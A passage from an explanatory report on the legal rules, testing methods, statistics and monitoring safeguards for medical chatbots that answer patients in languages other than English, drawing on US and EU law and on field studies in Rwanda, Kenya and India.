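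In a December 2024 letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights said that in an emergency, an ambulance crew with no interpreter may use machine translation at once, but a qualified translator must check it as soon as practicable. Where no review is necessary, the office asks organisations to warn patients that the translation may contain errors. The letter is guidance and does not bind the public. HHS has since announced the withdrawal of several of the office's documents in *Rescission of Office for Civil Rights Documents under Executive Order 14192*. Nguyen was still citing the letter in May 2026, but a hospital should confirm that it has not been withdrawn before relying on the emergency exception.

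These rules do not fit chatbots well. The regulation defines machine translation as automated, text-based translation between languages. A chatbot that writes its answer directly in Spanish has no English text to translate, so, read literally, the regulation does not require anyone to review the answer. If the chatbot writes in English first and then translates the answer into Spanish, a translator would have to check any medical answer before the patient saw it. The patient could not tell these two chatbots apart, and the one exempt from review might be less accurate. Nguyen concludes that the law does not clearly include or exclude AI.

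A hospital would be unwise to rely on this gap, because its general duty to provide meaningful access applies however the chatbot produces Spanish. One practical solution is to have translators approve a fixed set of answers for the most dangerous topics and let the model choose among them.

Some states have added their own rules. According to Nguyen, Texas requires health providers to disclose their use of AI in services or treatment, and California requires a disclaimer on AI communications not reviewed by a human. A bill still before the California senate in May 2026 would specify that AI without human review is not a "qualified interpreter" or "qualified translator".

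### Tools that help clinicians decide

A separate rule, section 92.210, forbids an organisation to discriminate through any tool it uses to support clinical decisions. The organisation must also make reasonable efforts to identify which of these tools use "input variables or factors" that measure race, national origin or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. HHS gave organisations until about May 2025 to comply with these two additional duties.

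The drafters seem to have had in mind formulas that take race as an input. A language model has no separate input for race, but it processes the language of every question, and the regulation counts language as part of national origin. If a hospital's system feeds a patient's preferred language into the model along with the rest of the record, the duty to look for risks very likely applies. If a nurse types an English summary of what a Somali-speaking patient told her, it is harder to say that any input measures national origin. The general ban on discrimination applies in both cases.

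The rule concerns clinical decision-making, so it may not cover a chatbot that advises patients directly. A chatbot that sorts patients into "see a doctor today" and "wait" comes close to clinical decision-making, especially if staff act on its output.

### The position in late 2026

The language rules that HHS adopted in 2024 were still in force, unchanged, in July 2026. A federal court struck down parts of the same regulations in October 2025, but only those on gender identity. HHS confirmed in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the national origin protections. The government's July 2026 list of planned regulations includes a new proposal on Section 1557, according to the Center for Reproductive Rights' *Trump administration releases the long overdue 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026). The Center expects the proposal to deal with sex discrimination.

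Other federal policy has moved away from supporting languages besides English. In March 2025, President Trump made English the official language of the United States and revoked an order from 2000 directing federal agencies to serve people with limited English. That July, the Department of Justice issued guidance directing agencies to consider English-only services where the law allows, according to Family Voices. The department also suspended lep.gov, a website with resources for planning language services, according to its *Limited English Proficiency* (2025). In its 2024 letter, HHS had recommended that site to hospitals for finding out which languages their patients speak.

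KFF's *Designating English as the Official Language of the United States* (2025) explains that the order and the guidance apply only to federal agencies. Hospitals and insurers still have duties under Section 1557, and several states, including New York and California, have language laws too. But hospitals may have fewer federally translated materials, and some may wrongly conclude that the rules no longer apply.

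Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS's regulations under Title VI also used to forbid practices that had a discriminatory effect without a discriminatory purpose, known as disparate impact. Most language gaps would be of this kind. In July 2026 HHS removed this ban from its regulations, following a similar Department of Justice rule in the Federal Register (2025). HHS argued that the old rules went beyond the law and encouraged organisations to make decisions based on race. It will still treat statistical differences between groups as possible evidence of intent.

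Critics reply that unfair barriers often look neutral. The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* says the rule took away a powerful tool against policies that harm people with limited English. A hospital chatbot that works well in English but badly in Somali illustrates their concern, because the hospital offers everyone the same product and no one there wants Somali speakers to get bad advice. LeadingAge (2026), an association of care providers for older people, notes that a 2001 Supreme Court decision already prevented individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI. With the regulations gone, they effectively have no remedy for it under that law.

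LeadingAge says that the HHS change applies only to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its grounds and means of enforcement from older civil rights laws, including Title VI, so a hospital might argue that Section 1557 also forbids only intentional discrimination based on national origin. In December 2025, before HHS changed its regulations, Youdelman and de Kervor wrote that both laws cover unintentional discrimination. The duty to provide meaningful access is less open to this argument, because hospitals must take steps to meet it whatever they intended. A patient who got a dangerous answer in Vietnamese would therefore probably have a stronger complaint about access than about discriminatory effects.

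Patients can complain to the HHS civil rights office, which can seek a voluntary agreement, order a remedy or eventually move to cut off funds. The office still acts on failures of communication. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced an agreement with a Pennsylvania hospital over the emergency care of a deaf patient, although that was a disability case. Language barriers remain common despite the rules. In KFF's survey, 48% of adults with limited English had faced at least one in health care in the previous three years.

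### European law and WHO guidance

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, software counts as a medical device mainly if its manufacturer says it is intended for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment. General-purpose software does not become a medical device just because people use it for health. An app that a company sells as a symptom checker is therefore likely to need approval, while a general chatbot that answers the same questions may not.

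The regulation's language rules mostly concern the label and instructions, which manufacturers must supply in the official languages that each member state chooses. An app with perfect instructions in Estonian could still give poor advice in that language.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses the problem more directly. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a medical device that an outside body must assess, or a safety component of one. Developers of high-risk systems must use data that represent the people and places the system is for, and must check the data for biases that could affect health. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups. The Act sets no minimum performance for each language, but a regulator could reasonably treat Estonian speakers as a group and ask how well the system performs for them. A company that sells in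 Estonia should expect this. The original timetable applied these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay.

The World Health Organization published guidance on large multi-modal models (models that handle images or sound as well as text) in January 2024. It recommends that independent auditors assess these models after release when organisations use them on a large scale, and publish results by type of user, such as by age, race or disability. Language belongs on that list for the same reasons. The guidance also asks developers to involve patients and health workers from the start. It is non-binding advice to governments and companies.

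American law focuses on the care a patient receives, while European law focuses on the product a company sells. Neither provides a way for a hospital to check whether its chatbot is good enough in Somali, so the hospital needs its own test.

### A test for each language

A hospital or ministry should test each language it plans to offer with two sets of questions. The first should come from people who speak the language, in their own words. With permission, staff could collect messages that patients have sent to a clinic, keeping the misspellings, slang and mixed alphabets. If the chatbot accepts speech, they should use recordings. This set shows how well the chatbot serves the people who will use it.

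The second set should contain the same questions in English and the other language, written or checked by bilingual clinicians. Questions originally written in each language are not enough on their own for a comparison, because one language's set may be harder.

At least two clinicians who speak the language and work where the users live should score every answer against local guidelines, without knowing which model produced it. To keep stricter reviewers from distorting the comparison between languages, bilingual reviewers can score both languages, or all reviewers can first score a shared batch of answers and discuss their disagreements. A model judge can save time later, but only after its scores have matched the clinicians' scores in that language.

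Reviewers should record accuracy, omissions and safety separately, because the studies of the hip disease and of *MIRA* found answers that were accurate but left out useful advice. Each score needs a minimum standard, and most also need a limit on the gap with English (see the discussion of baselines). The numbers in this table are only examples, and a service for emergencies would need stricter ones.

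| Score | What counts against an answer | Minimum standard | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A false statement that could change a decision | At most 15% of answers | 5 points |
| Omissions | A missing warning sign, next step or local fact | At most 20% of answers | 5 points |
| Safety | Advice that could cause serious harm | Under 1% of answers | The minimum is enough |

### How many answers a test needs

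Suppose that a chatbot makes errors in about 10% of its English answers, and the hospital wants to show that the rate in Swahili is at most 5 points higher. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of passing a chatbot whose gap is really 5 points. It also wants an 80% chance of passing one with no gap. If the English and Swahili questions are separate samples, the number of answers it needs in each language is

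n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / d²

The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a one-sided significance level of 5% and a power of 80%. The error rates in the two languages are p₁ and p₂, and d is the limit minus the true gap. If both rates are 10% and the limit is 5 points, the required sample is 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.0025, or about 446 answers per language.

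The number rises quickly under less favourable assumptions.

| Error rate in English | True error rate in the other language | Limit on the gap | Answers needed per language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5 points | 446 |
| 20% | 20% | 5 points | 792 |
| 10% | 10% | 3 points | 1,237 |
| 10% | 12% | 5 points | 1,344 |

With 446 answers in each language and 45 errors in English, the Swahili version would pass with up to 52 errors. At 53 errors, the measured gap would be only 1.8 percentage points, but the margin of error would extend past 5, so the hospital could not rule out a 5-point gap. Failing the test would mean that the hospital does not yet know enough to offer the Swahili version, but it would not prove that this version is much worse than the English one.

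Asking the same questions in both languages reduces the number of questions needed, because a hard question tends to be hard in both. If the chatbot is right in one language and wrong in the other on 10% of the questions, and these errors are split evenly between the languages, about 248 matched questions are enough. Repeating questions helps much less, because asking 45 questions ten times gives 450 answers but covers only 45 medical problems.

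Most published studies that resemble real use are too small. The next table gives the smallest gap in error rates between languages that each study would have an 80% chance of ruling out for one model, assuming a 10% error rate in both languages and separate samples. The studies with matched questions could rule out somewhat smaller gaps.

| Study | Questions per language | Smallest gap it could rule out |
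|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues, hip disease | 36 | 18 points |
| Chen and colleagues, matched vaccine questions | 100 | 11 points |
| Wu and colleagues, yes-or-no health questions | 150 | 9 points |
| *HealMed*, open-ended questions | 400 | 5 points |
| *HealMed*, fixed-option questions | 600 | 4 points |
| Yang and colleagues, GlobMed-Bench | 9,670 | 1 point |

The three largest sets rely on exam-style questions or a model judge. The hip study used patients' questions and specialist reviewers, but it is the smallest. A hospital that wants both realistic questions and a reliable result will have to do much of the testing itself.

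The calculation applied earlier to the hip study gives the number of answers reviewers must check for serious errors. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of answers are dangerous, they must find no dangerous answers in a sample of 299. If they find one in 446, the upper limit on the true rate is just over 1%, and the chatbot narrowly fails. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 2,995 answers with none dangerous.

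A hospital can manage this review, but it is hard for a small clinic. If two clinicians each spend five minutes on an answer, reviewing 446 answers takes about 74 hours of clinician time per language. Clinics that serve the same communities could share the questions and results, as long as they use the same version of the chatbot with the same instructions.

### Field studies in local languages

Testing the quality of a model's answers does not show whether people use them well, and few studies have looked at this in languages other than English.

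In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, one of the largest studies of real questions, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in four districts of Rwanda. Five models and local clinicians answered a sample of the questions, and experts rated the answers on 11 qualities. All five models scored higher than the clinicians, even in Kinyarwanda, where the models' scores were slightly lower. Each model answer cost less than a five-hundredth as much as a clinician's.

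This is encouraging because both the questions and the human answers used for comparison were local. However, comparing written answers favours a model, because it can write several well-organised paragraphs in seconds, while a busy clinician may write two lines. Clinicians also usually examine the patient. The study did not measure whether health workers would treat people better if they used a chatbot.

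*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) came closer to that with a study of 39,849 visits to 15 Nairobi clinics run by the company Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Kenyan clinicians generally write their notes in English, so the study provides little evidence about advice in Swahili, but it suggests that a health service can help Swahili-speaking patients through clinicians who use a model in English.

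Two Indian projects kept experts involved in the answers. One is CataractBot, described by Ramjee and colleagues in a paper of the same name. It uses hospital-approved material to answer questions about cataract surgery in English and several Indian languages, including Hindi. It replies at once, and a doctor or coordinator then confirms or corrects the reply. In a trial with 49 patients and relatives, users said they trusted it because of this check. The delay is a weakness, since someone may act on the first reply before an expert has checked it.

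ASHABot, a related WhatsApp service, helps community health workers in India. It sends questions it cannot answer to the workers' supervisors and can use their replies in later answers. Ramjee and colleagues (2025) found that health workers used it for basic or sensitive questions they were embarrassed to ask a supervisor. They also treated its answers as authoritative, which is risky if the answers are wrong. Supervisors learned from the questions but worried about the extra work and about being held responsible.

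None of these studies compared patients' health between languages. Together, they support using models where a health worker or doctor can catch mistakes. The evidence is weaker for letting a chatbot advise patients in Kinyarwanda or Hindi when nobody checks its answers.

### Safeguards during use

A chatbot that has passed its test can still fail when users ask about new topics or the developer changes the model. The provider should first state on the opening screen which languages it has tested, in each of those languages. If someone writes in another language, the chatbot should explain in that language that it cannot give medical advice in it, and show how to reach a person. A human translator should write this message in advance, because a model that is weak in Hausa may also write the message badly. US hospitals already have to post notices of free language help in at least the 15 languages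 most common among people with limited English in their state, and they could reuse those notices in a chatbot.

When a chatbot hands a patient over to a person, the handover must also work in the patient's language. Connecting a Somali speaker to an English-speaking nurse is of little use unless an interpreter joins the call. The nurse should see the original Somali conversation alongside any English translation, which should be labelled as machine translation. If no interpreter is available at night, the chatbot should say so and tell the patient where to go instead, and it should not suggest that a child interpret.

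A chatbot should take emergency numbers from a list that staff maintain for each country, not from the model's training, and it should choose the number by the person's location instead of their language. When it doesn't know the location, it can tell the person to call the local emergency number or go to the nearest hospital. It should give this advice before asking where they are.

Monitoring has to be separate for each language. Suppose that 2% of questions are in Somali and an update raises the error rate in Somali from 10% to 30%. If the error rate in other languages stays at 10%, the overall rate rises only to 10.4%, which is easy to miss. Counting complaints may not reveal the problem either, since people who get bad answers may stop using the service.

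Clinicians could review 100 random answers per language each month. They would find 17 or more errors in about 2% of months if the true error rate is 10%, and in about 81% of months if the rate has doubled to 20%. The provider could therefore pause medical advice in a language whenever reviewers find 17 or more errors. Even if the error rate stays at 10%, there is about a 22% chance of at least one false alarm over a year, so a pause should lead to a larger review rather than straight to permanent withdrawal.

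If reviewers find even one answer that could have killed someone, the provider should block that topic in every language the same day, without waiting for 16 more errors, and keep it blocked until it knows the cause. The provider should also repeat the full test before switching to a new model, since a newer model can be worse in a particular language, as the *HealMed* results for Zulu showed.

Before launch, the provider should write down these rules and who has the authority to apply them. Once thousands of people depend on a service, its managers will find it much harder to decide that 17 errors are too many.

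### The cost of waiting

People go without a possibly useful tool while it is being tested. Whether the wait is worth it depends on what they would do without the chatbot, how likely it is to give bad advice, and how long the test takes.

Suppose Swahili speakers would ask a chatbot 10,000 health questions a month. Without it, they make a wrong decision 30% of the time. The developers think there is a 70% chance that the chatbot would cut that rate to 15% and a 30% chance that it would raise it to 40%. A three-month test would show which is true. The table gives the expected number of wrong decisions over a year, compared with 36,000 if nobody releases the chatbot.

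| Plan | Expected wrong decisions in a year |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone and never test | 27,000 |
| Test for three months, then release only if it is good | 26,550 |
| Release to everyone, test for three months, withdraw if it is bad | 24,300 |

Releasing the chatbot while testing it looks best, and not releasing it at all is by far the worst. This supports the objection to long approval processes, because each month of testing before release leaves Swahili speakers with the 30% error rate. But the calculation treats every wrong decision as equally harmful. If the chatbot turns out to be bad, early release causes 3,000 extra wrong decisions before anyone withdraws it, and some of them could be fatal. The people harmed would not have agreed to take part in a test.

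A shorter test removes most of the conflict. If the test takes one month, testing first leads to 24,450 wrong decisions and early release leads to 23,700, a difference of about 3%. One month is realistic for a hospital that has already recruited its reviewers, since the scoring takes only about 74 hours. Most of the delay comes from finding clinicians and collecting questions, which a provider can do while building the chatbot.

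During that month, a small group of patients could use the chatbot, with a clinician approving each answer before it is sent. They would get help sooner, and their messages would supply the native-language questions the test needs. This would suit questions that can wait a few hours, and the service should send anyone with urgent symptoms straight to emergency care.

If the English version of a chatbot is ready first, a hospital can launch it as long as patients who use other languages can get answers to the same questions from a nurse with an interpreter, free and without a long wait. Using a nurse and an interpreter costs more per question than using a chatbot, which gives the hospital a reason to finish testing the other languages.
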